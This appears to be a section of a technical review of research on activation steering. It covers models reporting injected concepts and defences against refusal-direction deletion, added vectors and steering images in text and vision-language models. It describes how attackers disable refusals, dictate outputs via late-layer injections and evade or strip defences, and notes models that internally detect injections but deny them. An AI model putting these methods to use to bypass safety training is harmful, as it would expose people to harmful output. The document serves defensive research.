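Some models can report injections without being trained to. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. The injections were all made in text conversations. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named about 20% of concepts at the most favourable layer and strength, with no false positives in 100 trials. Lindsey counted only answers that reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since a model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own words. Opus 4.1 reported random vectors only when they were about four times as strong, and then only 9 in 100.

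A model can answer "yes" when asked whether it is being steered without having detected anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections made the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which entirely explained its apparent success at detecting them. Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions and found no such shift. Llama could still identify which of ten sentences had received an injection up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, but only for injections in early layers.

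Models are better at noticing that they are being steered than at naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open text models often detected an anomaly without identifying it, and instead guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". An operator should therefore treat a report as a reason to investigate, and not rely on the concept it names.

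Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen text model that normally denied any injection, even though its middle layers carried clear signs of one. These signs weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and the false-positive rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

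*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced this default denial in Gemma-3-27B, using text prompts. Soon after an injection, many small features respond to it and together suppress later features that would otherwise produce a "no". When the suppression is too weak, the model denies the injection. Naming the injected concept relies on largely different parts of the model.

The researchers found two ways to increase detection. Deleting the refusal direction raised it from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false positives from 0% to 7.3%. This is no use as a defence because it also makes models comply with harmful requests. Training a single vector that stays on permanently raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false positives. A single vector changes the model far less than a LoRA correction does, so it might reduce general ability less, and it seems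 a better starting point for a defender.

The refusal result suggests another reason why the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests. Chat models learn to deny having thoughts or inner states, and this denial may be partly the same learned behaviour as refusal. Training a model to say "yes, I detect a thought" could therefore weaken both. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes the same tension. However, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also erode refusals, so testing this explanation would also require the control described above.

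### Models that correct themselves

A model may also recover from steering without being asked to report it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five text-only models towards topics unrelated to the question. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while steered towards body positions, it began by writing about standing and sitting. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, with a stray reference to optics.

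This kind of recovery is rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts.

However, reading off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, even if the model does not detect the vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model as if it had written them. The unsteered copy corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In the same comparison, the steered model corrected itself in 2 to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time, so active steering makes recovery harder.

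The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The steered model's text scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no help, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage, and 54.5 in its own text after a correction. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half the improvement. The rest might come from internal resistance to the vector, or from a correction being more useful context than an ordinary passage.

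Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8% of steered responses, with almost no added effort. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction was less promising. It made the model restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed. The training did not include steering, and adding it might have made a difference.

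These experiments used steering that pushed the answer visibly off topic. A fluent but false answer, a recommendation for one brand, or a polite refusal gives the model much less to react to. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering towards harmful content to later work, and warn that resistance to steering could weaken an operator's own safety vectors.

### Injected concepts in vision-language models

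No one appears to have published an attempt to train a vision-language model to report steering. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six such models without training them to do this. They injected a concept and asked each model what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly succeeded. With a plain grey image, it detected 44.7% of injections and correctly named 34.7% without claiming to see the concept. It gave three false alarms in 972 clean trials. When the prompt instead asked for the first word that came to mind, the same injections produced the concept's name only 3.3% of the time, so steering towards the word does not explain the result. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of injections but named only about 3%.

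Gemma mostly lost this ability when the image showed an unrelated object, with detection falling to 15.3% and correct naming to 2.7%. Asking about the injection before asking about the image reduced correct naming to zero, even on the grey image.

The injection site made the biggest difference. When a concept's visual direction was added to the image tokens at layer 21, Gemma described the absent object as present in 47% of trials and never reported an injection. Directions added inside the image encoder had the same effect in up to 43% of trials. But random vectors added to the image tokens led to injection reports in up to 46% of trials. Gemma could therefore report some injections at the image tokens, but it described the injected concepts as part of the picture.

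The same mistake affected ordinary captions. With the visual direction added, 87% of Gemma's captions for real photographs mentioned an object that was not in the photo; without the injection, none did. A defender who relied on the model's own reports would therefore probably miss a shift that arrives through the image. Image generators produce no text, so they cannot make such reports.

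## Adversarial training against injected directions

Training a model to report injected vectors made it easier to steer, so a defender who wants resistance has to train for it directly. Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it to behave normally anyway. In text-only models, attacks that delete the refusal direction succeeded on more than half of harmful requests without such training and on 0 to 37% with it. Much less evidence exists for attacks that add a vector.

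### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower a loss L, which measures how far its answer is from the desired one. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside this process. For each example x with desired answer y, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the defender adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss:

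min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x + δ)), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model's early layers, g is the remaining layers, ‖δ‖ is the length of the change δ, and ε is the maximum length allowed. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so the text version adds δ to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attacker inside the model:

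min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The change δ is now a steering vector chosen separately for each example, whereas a real attacker usually has to use the same vector on every prompt.

This training can make refusals harder to disable by changing the weights that later layers apply to an activation. Suppose a harmful request gives the activation (3, 4) and a harmless one gives (0, 0). Later layers compute a weighted sum of the two numbers and refuse if it is more than half its usual value for harmful requests. With weights (1, 0), the usual sum is 3 and the threshold is 1.5, so a push of length 2 can lower the sum to 1 and make the model comply. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the usual sum is 5 and the threshold is 2.5. A push of length 2 can then lower the sum only to 3, so the model still refuses.

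A push of length 3 would succeed against either set of weights. Deleting everything along (3, 4) would also succeed, because it leaves (0, 0), which looks harmless whatever the weights. The model can withstand this deletion only if there is evidence of harm elsewhere, such as in another layer or along another direction.

The main methods simulate different attacks:

| Method | Simulated attack | Where it acts |
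|---|---|---|
| Continuous adversarial training | Pushes towards a harmful answer | Token embeddings |
| LAT | Pushes that raise the loss, or in a targeted version, pushes towards a harmful answer | Residual stream |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | Deletion of the refusal direction | Every layer, on harmful requests |
| DeepRefusal | Deletion of the refusal direction, and answers that begin harmfully | Random layers and tokens |
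| Extended refusal | None (it changes the example answers) | – |

### Refusal-feature adversarial training

Searching for the worst perturbation δ takes many extra runs of the model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) avoid this search in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. Their method, ReFAT, deletes the refusal direction from the model's activations during training. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak all shifted activations roughly opposite to that direction, and that restoring the refusal component made the jailbreaks fail.

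They also compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions and concluded that, when taken from the last few layers, it comes close to the worst possible perturbation. This is weak evidence, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter to the model's behaviour. Even if the refusal direction beats 99 random ones, a proper search could still find a worse one.

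ReFAT trains on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. On a random share of the harmful requests, it deletes the refusal direction at every layer, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from a small sample of requests. After training, the model runs without this deletion.

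Yu and colleagues tested three text-only chat models on 400 harmful requests. Their attack reset the refusal component at every layer to its average value on harmless prompts. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The middle column is a control trained on the same data without any deletion.

| Text-only model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
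| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The simulated deletion produced most of the improvement on Llama and Mistral, but on Gemma extra refusal examples alone accounted for about two-thirds of it. Other forms of adversarial training did worse against this attack. After continuous adversarial training, the attack still succeeded 36.5 to 67.2% of the time on the three models. After LAT, it succeeded 45.0% of the time on Llama, the only model on which Yu and colleagues tried LAT.

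ReFAT reduced the models' abilities only slightly. MMLU scores changed by less than one point, and scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell by at most 0.26. On XSTest, which measures over-refusal using harmless requests that look risky, compliance fell from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral and hardly changed for the other two models. Ordinary refusal training lowered Mistral's compliance by the same amount, so the deletion was probably not the cause. But the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts, so over-refusal may be higher on unfamiliar requests.

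The method needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, while LAT needs about 11 times as many.

### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, delete the direction at random places instead of everywhere. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one refusal direction r of length 1 before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it changes each activation h to

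h' = h − Q·M·(r·h)·r

For each layer, Q is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. M is drawn the same way for each token within the layer. At the recommended setting of p = 0.5, the deletion therefore happens at about a quarter of the positions. Because the residual stream is a running total, a deletion removes whatever earlier layers wrote along r at that token, and later layers have to write it again. The model learns to rebuild its refusal after deletions at many different combinations of layers and tokens.

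DeepRefusal also trains the model to stop and refuse after an answer has begun with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text. Training took about 45 minutes per model on one data-centre GPU.

The researchers tested four text-only models on 500 harmful requests. They deleted either the original model's refusal direction or one recomputed on the trained model.

| Text-only model | Original model | DeepRefusal, original's direction | DeepRefusal, own direction |
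|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.8% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

For Mistral, the direction came from a version with ordinary refusal training. On Llama-2, the attacker's choice of direction mattered. A defender who tested only the original model's direction would have reported complete protection, but an attacker who recomputed it would succeed more than a third of the time. On Llama-3, Xie and colleagues also tried three other ways of computing a refusal direction. These attacks succeeded 47 to 91% of the time on the original model and at most 1.3% of the time on the trained one.

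The protection depends heavily on how often training deletes the direction. The next table gives results for Llama-3 at several values of p. (Deletion succeeded 3.3% of the time at p = 0.5 here and 0.2% in the main test, so results vary somewhat between experiments.)

| Llama-3-8B | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion succeeded | 77.7% | 79.7% | 73.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
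| Harmless requests refused | 20.0% | 22.0% | 23.5% | 28.5% | 40.5% | 49.5% |

Almost all the protection appears between 0.3 and 0.5. A defender who chose a mild setting to keep the model helpful would still cause a little over-refusal and gain almost no protection.

DeepRefusal changed MMLU scores by less than one point on all four models and lowered GSM8K scores by at most 3 points. MT-Bench scores fell on every model, by 0.4 to 0.95. Ordinary refusal training lowered them by 0.3 to 1.2, so much of this loss probably comes from the training data rather than the deletions. DeepRefusal models refused between 8.5% (Mistral) and 30.5% (Gemma) of 200 harmless requests that looked risky. The paper doesn't report this rate for the original models, so the increase is unknown.

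The paper also casts some doubt on ReFAT. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, deletion still succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama-3, compared with the 10.4% Yu and colleagues had reported for ReFAT on the same model. Differences between the attacks may explain part of the gap. Yu and colleagues altered a separate direction at each layer, both in training and in the test, while Xie and colleagues deleted one carefully chosen direction everywhere. Each defence may work best against the kind of deletion used in its training.

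However, the recomputed version may not reproduce ReFAT faithfully. It also failed 76.2% of the time when the attacker supplied a harmful opening, although its training should have prepared it for that. A model trained on such openings without any deletion failed only 3% of the time, so something else may have gone wrong when training the recomputed version.

### Changing how the model refuses

Chat models tend to refuse in short stock phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity is why a single direction captures so much of the refusal behaviour. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses and explains why.

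They fine-tuned three text-only models on these extended refusals and 5,711 ordinary examples. They then computed a refusal direction for each model and deleted it by editing the weights, which is equivalent to deleting it from the activations. The test used 550 harmful questions.

| Text-only model | Refused after deletion, original | Refused after deletion, extended refusal | MMLU, original | MMLU, extended refusal |
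|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9% | 59.6% |

The refusal rates come from an AI judge that classified answers as safe or unsafe, and it may have classified incoherent answers as safe. After the deletion, about 11% of the trained Llama-2's answers were incoherent. Even if the judge classified all of those as refusals, the model still refused about 82% of the time.

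Why the method works is less clear. The experiment has no control that pairs the same harmful prompts with ordinary short refusals. Extra refusal training helped Gemma considerably in the ReFAT experiments, so some of the benefit here may come from that training rather than from the longer answers.

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the training spreads the refusal signal over many directions. As evidence, they report that deleting the refusal direction shortened the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B and 13% in the trained version. The Llama-2 results fit this explanation less well. After deletion, the original model rarely refused even though its distance was 83, compared with 61 in the trained model, which nearly always refused.

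Timing could be another explanation. The trained model begins with a neutral overview and refuses a few sentences later, but the attack used a direction computed from activations on the prompt. An attacker who measured activations during the answer, just before the refusal, might find a more damaging direction. The paper does not report that test.

The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 10 to 18%. Refusals also became longer. The researchers did not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, which is a serious gap for a method that fine-tunes on thousands of refusals.

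### Latent adversarial training and a more damaging vector

LAT most closely resembles training against an injected vector, but it has not protected models well when their refusal directions are deleted. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the unchanged text-only Llama-2-7B chat model with a version trained on perturbed embeddings and another trained with LAT at the fourth layer. They then computed refusal directions and deleted them at every layer while the models responded to 520 harmful requests. The table shows how often each model still refused.

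| Llama-2-7B version | Original's direction deleted | Own direction deleted | LAT model's direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 24.0% | 38.1% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 25.8% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

The LAT model refused 5.4 points more often than the original model when the original's direction was deleted, and 3.5 points less often when its own direction was deleted. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so neither shows much about which model is more robust.

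The clearest result is that the LAT model's direction did more damage than the original model's to all three models, by 9 to 10 points each. Abbas and colleagues found that LAT had concentrated the differences between harmful and harmless activations. Two directions accounted for about 74% of their variation in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original. A simple average of these differences may therefore capture more of the refusal signal in the LAT model.

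A model tested only against its own direction can seem more robust than it is, because that direction may be a poor attack. The model with embedding training seemed the most robust on this test, refusing 38.1% of the time, but it refused only 13.7% of the time under the LAT model's direction. A defender should therefore test against directions from several related models, since an attacker can use any of them.

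LAT also helped little against deletion in other tests. On Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues found that deletion succeeded 91.0% of the time after LAT and 92.5% without it. They also found that the GSM8K score fell from 75.4% to 60.4%.

Estimates of LAT's over-refusal depend on the test. Yu and colleagues found that a LAT version of Llama-3-8B complied with 98% of the XSTest prompts. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that LAT raised Llama-3-8B's refusals from 7.4% to 38.4% on OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. ReFAT, which had low over-refusal on XSTest, might also do worse on OR-Bench.

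### Why a robustness claim needs a limit

All these tests restrict the attacker to deleting a direction. If the attacker could write anything into the activations, no training could protect the model. Suppose the attacker adds a·v to an activation h, and the later layers together add R(a). The final activation is then

h_final = h + a·v + R(a)

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that every entry of R(a) stays within a fixed bound, however large a becomes, because each layer first rescales its input to a standard size. As a grows, the term a·v therefore becomes much larger than the other two. The model also rescales the final activation before choosing the next word, so only its direction affects that choice, and that direction approaches the direction of v.

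For example, suppose h and R(a) are each at most 10 units long and v has length 1. At a = 1,000, the final activation points within about one degree of v for every prompt. Training can change the bound on R(a), but the attacker chooses a after training ends.

The closer to the output an attacker injects a vector, the fewer layers remain to counteract it. No layers remain after the last one, so an attacker who can inject a different vector there for each output token can effectively dictate the answer, whatever the model's weights.

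Anyone claiming that a model resists injection needs to specify how large a change the claim covers, at which layers, and whether the vector can vary from word to word. The size should be given relative to the model's normal activations. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), typical activation lengths differed between models by a factor of more than 500. An injected vector of length 10 would be twice as long as a typical activation of length 5, but only 0.4% as long as one of length 2,500.

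That study built its controls into language models during pretraining, then subtracted the matching direction from the activations three-quarters of the way through the layers, at up to twice the typical activation norm. This weakened the built-in controls about as much as it weakened steering added after training, so adding the controls during pretraining did not solve the problem either.

Attackers usually need fluent output. A single very large vector makes the model predict the same next word after every prompt, so it can't produce instructions or a convincing advertisement. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) finds that, at small strengths, a vector's effect grows in proportion to its length, while the drop in the chance of answering general questions correctly grows with the square of the length. A defence that works until the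 vector is strong enough to make answers useless would therefore stop many real attacks, even though a stronger vector could break it.

The need for fluent text limits some attackers much less. An attacker who wants the model to refuse every request only needs it to produce a stock refusal. Attacking an image-retrieval model such as BLIP requires no fluent text, because the model returns a ranking. An attacker can also avoid the problem by changing the injected vector from word to word, since each vector can then lead to a sensible next word.

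### Removing a direction and adding one

A model trained to resist deletion of a direction r may not resist attacks that add a vector. If r has length 1, deleting it from an activation h is the same as adding −(r·h)·r, so h determines the size of the change. When h extends 3 units along r, deletion reduces that component to 0. An attacker who adds −8r takes it to −5, where the model may never have had to refuse during training. The attacker can also add a vector in a different direction.

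The experiments on ReFAT, DeepRefusal, extended refusal and LAT tested resistance to changes inside the model only by deleting the refusal component or resetting it to a harmless level. They did not add vectors of a chosen strength to suppress refusals, cause them, or promote a brand. Training a model to refuse on weaker internal evidence might make it easier to push the model into refusing harmless requests. Over-refusal rises at high values of p, which is consistent with this, but nobody appears to have tested it with an injected vector.

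There are many directions to defend against. Chen and colleagues learned 512 directions for each of three text-only models without using any jailbreak examples. On average, 148 to 267 of them made the model comply with a given harmful request when added to its activations. The directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.11. The models had not been adversarially trained, so the result does not show how many directions would still work after ReFAT or DeepRefusal. However, training against the removal of one direction covers only a small part of what an attacker could add.

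Chen and colleagues do train against additions, though they leave the language model's weights alone. Their method repeatedly searches for added directions that turn refusals into compliance and are hard to correct. It then trains a small separate network f to push the resulting activations back towards refusal. When the model runs, the correction takes several small steps:

h_next = h + η·∇f(h)

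Here ∇f(h) is the direction in which f rises fastest and η is the step size. The training keeps this correction close to zero on harmless requests.

The average harmfulness score across six kinds of jailbreak prompt fell from 14.9 to 4.0 on Llama-3-8B, from 59.7 to 5.3 on Mistral-7B and from 33.3 to 4.5 on Qwen2.5-7B. Refusals of harmless OR-Bench requests rose by 9 to 19 points. An adaptive attacker who optimised prompts against the defended Mistral raised the score for one jailbreak from 7.1 to 15.5, compared with 63.3 for the undefended model.

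These tests all used prompts, although the training simulates injected vectors. It is therefore unknown whether the method works against a new vector added by an attacker. An attacker who controls the code could also add the vector after the correction, or remove the correction.

McKenzie and colleagues saw Llama-3.3-70B occasionally recover from the effects of added vectors without adversarial training. They identified 26 internal features that seem to contribute to these recoveries, and disabling those features cut the rate of restarts by 25%. An attacker with access to the activations could presumably disable such features too.

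### Vision-language models

There appears to be little published work from 2025 and 2026 on activation-level adversarial training for vision-language models. Xie and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work and note that DeepRefusal would first need refusal directions that hold in a multimodal setting. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) addresses jailbreaks delivered through the input, not vectors added by altered code. Separate work on adversarial training for image generators aims mainly to keep erased concepts from returning.

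ReFAT would probably be the easiest of these methods to adapt, because it recomputes the direction during training and could do so from requests with images attached. The defender would also need harmful image-and-text requests paired with refusals. A model like LLaVA, which rarely refuses such requests, has to learn to refuse them before adversarial training can make the refusals robust.

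## Protecting vision-language models from images that act like steering vectors

Verifying a vision-language model's files does not protect it from input images that steer it. Phute and Balakrishnan showed on LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 that a single image can shift a model's behaviour about as much as a steering vector, and that the attacker needs no access to the running model. One possible defence is counter-steering, which pushes the model's activations away from a harmful direction as it generates its answer. Researchers have tested this mostly on ordinary adversarial images, which are altered to make a model answer harmful requests. Two counter-steering defences cut these images' success rate from 45–76% to 3–18%. Attackers who knew about the defence succeeded much more often, and none of the tests described here used an image built to imitate a steering vector.

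File checks and vector cleaning do not work against a steering image, because the image changes no files and there is no vector to edit. Activation monitors could still help, though a shift the model computes from a real input is harder to detect than an injected one. An attacker who controls only the image cannot switch off counter-steering, as malicious code could.

### How ASTRA finds and removes a harmful direction

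*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) introduces a defence called ASTRA. It subtracts a harmful direction from the activations, much as Konovalova and colleagues subtract a concept's vector in an image generator, but the amount ASTRA subtracts depends on the input.

To find the harmful direction, the researchers started with 16 adversarial images. An image enters the language layers as a series of visual tokens, and some contribute much more to the attack than others. For each image, the researchers hid a random set of tokens 96 times and measured how likely the model was each time to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". They fitted a linear model to these measurements to score each token's contribution. They then hid the 15 highest-scoring tokens and subtracted the resulting activation from the activation for the full image. They left the user's question blank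 for this step so that the direction would not depend on a particular request. The harmful direction v is the average difference over the 16 images.

At run time, ASTRA corrects the activation h at one middle layer for each token the model writes:

h' = h − α·max(c·‖h‖, 0)·v/‖v‖

Here α sets the strength, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and c is the cosine similarity between v and h − h₀. The reference h₀ is the average activation over many image-and-text queries. Subtracting it is necessary because activations tend to cluster around a point far from zero, so their original angles to v are nearly the same whether the input is harmful or not.

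Suppose each activation has two numbers, with v = (1, 0), h₀ = (9, 12) and α = 0.5. An adversarial image gives the activation (12, 16) and a harmless image gives (6, 8). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v, so without centring they look equally harmful. Subtracting h₀ gives (3, 4) for the adversarial image and (−3, −4) for the harmless one, whose similarities with v are 0.6 and −0.6. The adversarial activation has a length of 20, so ASTRA subtracts 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 6 along v, which gives (6, 16). It leaves the harmless activation unchanged because max(−0.6, 0) = 0.

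Without the maximum, the negative similarity would turn the subtraction into an addition. The harmless activation would move from (6, 8) to (9, 8), so the defence would push a harmless input in the harmful direction.

The correction can overshoot the reference instead of only deleting the harmful component, because its size grows with the length of the whole activation and not with the distance from the reference. In the example, the adversarial activation started 3 units beyond the reference along v and ended 3 units on the other side.

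Both centring and the choice of tokens affect how well the defence works. On Qwen2-VL-7B, adversarial images succeeded 25–73% of the time without centring and 5–18% with it. When Wang and colleagues kept the centring but computed v from the whole image, attacks succeeded 23–47% of the time. Steering with refusal vectors computed from written examples was also less effective, with attacks succeeding 22–53% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that textual and visual jailbreaks exploit different mechanisms, which is another reason not to rely on directions estimated from text alone.

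ASTRA's rule does not cover all steering images. An image that makes a model refuse everything would probably move its activations away from the harmful direction, and ASTRA is designed to ignore movement that way. Phute and Balakrishnan's images also changed the model's sycophancy and its acceptance of being shut down, and these changes may not involve the harmful direction at all. An operator would probably need a separate direction for each behaviour it wanted to protect, and a limit on how far the activations may move either way along it.

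### Three later designs

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, try to guarantee that harmless inputs stay unchanged. Their method, NullSteer, appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026. It collects activations from harmless inputs and finds the directions in which they have almost no component, which form their null space. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this space, and a learned matrix D turns that part into a push towards refusal:

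h' = h + λ·D·P·h

Here λ sets the steering strength. If harmless activations all lie along the first axis, P keeps only the second coordinate. A harmless activation of (5, 0) gives P·h = (0, 0), so no choice of D changes it. An activation of (3, 2) from an adversarial image gives (0, 2), which D converts into a shift in the activation.

The guarantee covers only activations that lie in the span of the harmless samples. Zhu and colleagues report that performance on ordinary tasks stopped improving at about eight harmless activations. Eight activations can span at most eight of a model's several thousand dimensions, so a new harmless input could still have a large component in the null space. The claim that the correction does little harm to ordinary tasks therefore rests mainly on experiments rather than on the proof.

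Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, compute a new vector for every input by comparing the model's activations with and without a safety reminder in the prompt. Such vectors are noisy. The researchers therefore collected many of them in advance and found the five directions that account for most of their variation, which they call a safety subspace. SafeSteer amplifies the part of each new vector inside this subspace and shrinks the rest. A small classifier then reads the activations and estimates the probability p that the input is harmful, which sets the strength of the push:

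α = α₀·(2p − 1)

With α₀ = 1, a probability of 0.9 gives a push of 0.8 towards safety. A probability of 0.1 gives −0.8, so SafeSteer pushes apparently harmless inputs away from safety, aiming to make the answers more informative. This seems risky, because if an attacker's image fooled the classifier, the defence would help the attack. The classifier's AUC was above 0.99 on all three models. However, the harmless inputs in that test all came from MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about pictures, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

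When the classifier flags an input as harmful, SafeSteer also adds a safety prefix to the model's response. On LLaVA-1.5, the classifier and prefix alone cut average attack success from 62.8% to 21.2%, about three-quarters of the total reduction. Adding steering cut it further to 5.9%.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, concentrate on finding a better vector. Their method, SPO-VLM, starts from a weighted sum of vectors computed from three datasets of toxic or harmful prompts. It then refines the sum by reinforcement learning on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, leaving the model's weights frozen. The training rewards answers that a toxicity classifier rates as clean and captions that match the picture. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the initial vector cut the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 75.0% to 11.0%, and the refinement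 lowered it to 6.4%.

### Results and effects on ordinary tasks

The table compares how well the four defences work against attackers who did not take them into account. The ranges for ASTRA and NullSteer cover adversarial images made under four settings for how far the attacker could change each pixel, from 16 steps out of 255 to no limit. The SafeSteer figures are averages over 40 harmful requests, each presented plainly and through seven kinds of jailbreak. Each pair of SPO-VLM figures gives results on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and Anthropic_Harmful. The last column gives MM-Vet scores out of 100 before and after adding the defence.

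| Defence | Vision-language model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | MiniGPT-4-13B | 44.6–53.6% | 9.1–15.5% | 19.4 → 20.6 |
| ASTRA | Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3–76.4% | 5.0–18.2% | 49.1 → 48.7 |
| ASTRA | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.8–56.4% | 4.6–13.6% | 32.6 → 30.6 |
| NullSteer | MiniGPT-4-13B | 44.6–53.6% | 7.3–13.6% | 19.4 → 21.1 |
| NullSteer | Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3–76.4% | 4.2–15.8% | 49.1 → 49.0 |
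| NullSteer | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.8–56.4% | 3.2–11.5% | 32.6 → 31.2 |
| SafeSteer | MiniGPT-4-7B | 25.6% | 1.8% | 23.3 → 23.0 |
| SafeSteer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.4% | 3.7% | 52.6 → 52.5 |
| SafeSteer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.8% | 5.9% | 28.1 → 29.8 |
| SPO-VLM | MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.2%, 73.5% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 32.6 → 31.1 |
| SPO-VLM | Qwen2-VL-7B | 75.0%, 55.2% | 6.4%, 4.5% | 49.1 → 49.8 |
| SPO-VLM | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.8%, 74.0% | 4.4%, 12.2% | 28.6 → 20.2 |

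NullSteer leads ASTRA by only 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, or fewer than three of the 110 test prompts. For MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL, Zhu and colleagues report undefended and ASTRA results identical to those in the ASTRA paper, so they probably reused the figures instead of repeating the experiments.

With an unaltered picture and no defence, MiniGPT-4 complied with 24.6% of the harmful requests and Qwen2-VL with none. ASTRA brought MiniGPT-4's compliance under attack below this baseline, but Qwen2-VL with ASTRA still complied with some requests when given the adversarial image.

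How well a defence works also depends on the kind of attack. When Zeng and colleagues tested ASTRA on their eight kinds of input, the average attack success rate on MiniGPT-4-7B fell only from 25.6% to 22.5%, and one jailbreak still worked 92.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues got better results against unfamiliar attacks, but the results varied by model. For images that combined generated scenes with written harmful text, ASTRA cut the success rate from 43.3% to 8.8% on MiniGPT-4-13B, but only from 61.3% to 40.0% on Qwen2-VL. A steering image would be another unfamiliar kind of attack, so the best figures in the table do not reliably predict how well these defences would work against one.

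Estimates of how much ASTRA harms performance on ordinary tasks differ. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered MM-Vet scores by at most about 2 points and did not lower scores on the harmless requests in XSTest. Wu and colleagues found that it lowered MM-Vet scores from 32.6 to 17.7 on MiniGPT-4 and from 28.6 to 14.9 on LLaVA. The two groups also reported very different scores for the undefended MiniGPT-4-13B (19.4 and 32.6), so they must have run the model or the benchmark differently. An operator would have to measure the effect on its own system.

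SPO-VLM did less damage than ASTRA in the same comparison, but it still lowered LLaVA's score by 8 points on MM-Vet and 14 on another question-answering test. These drops are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method does not compromise visual understanding.

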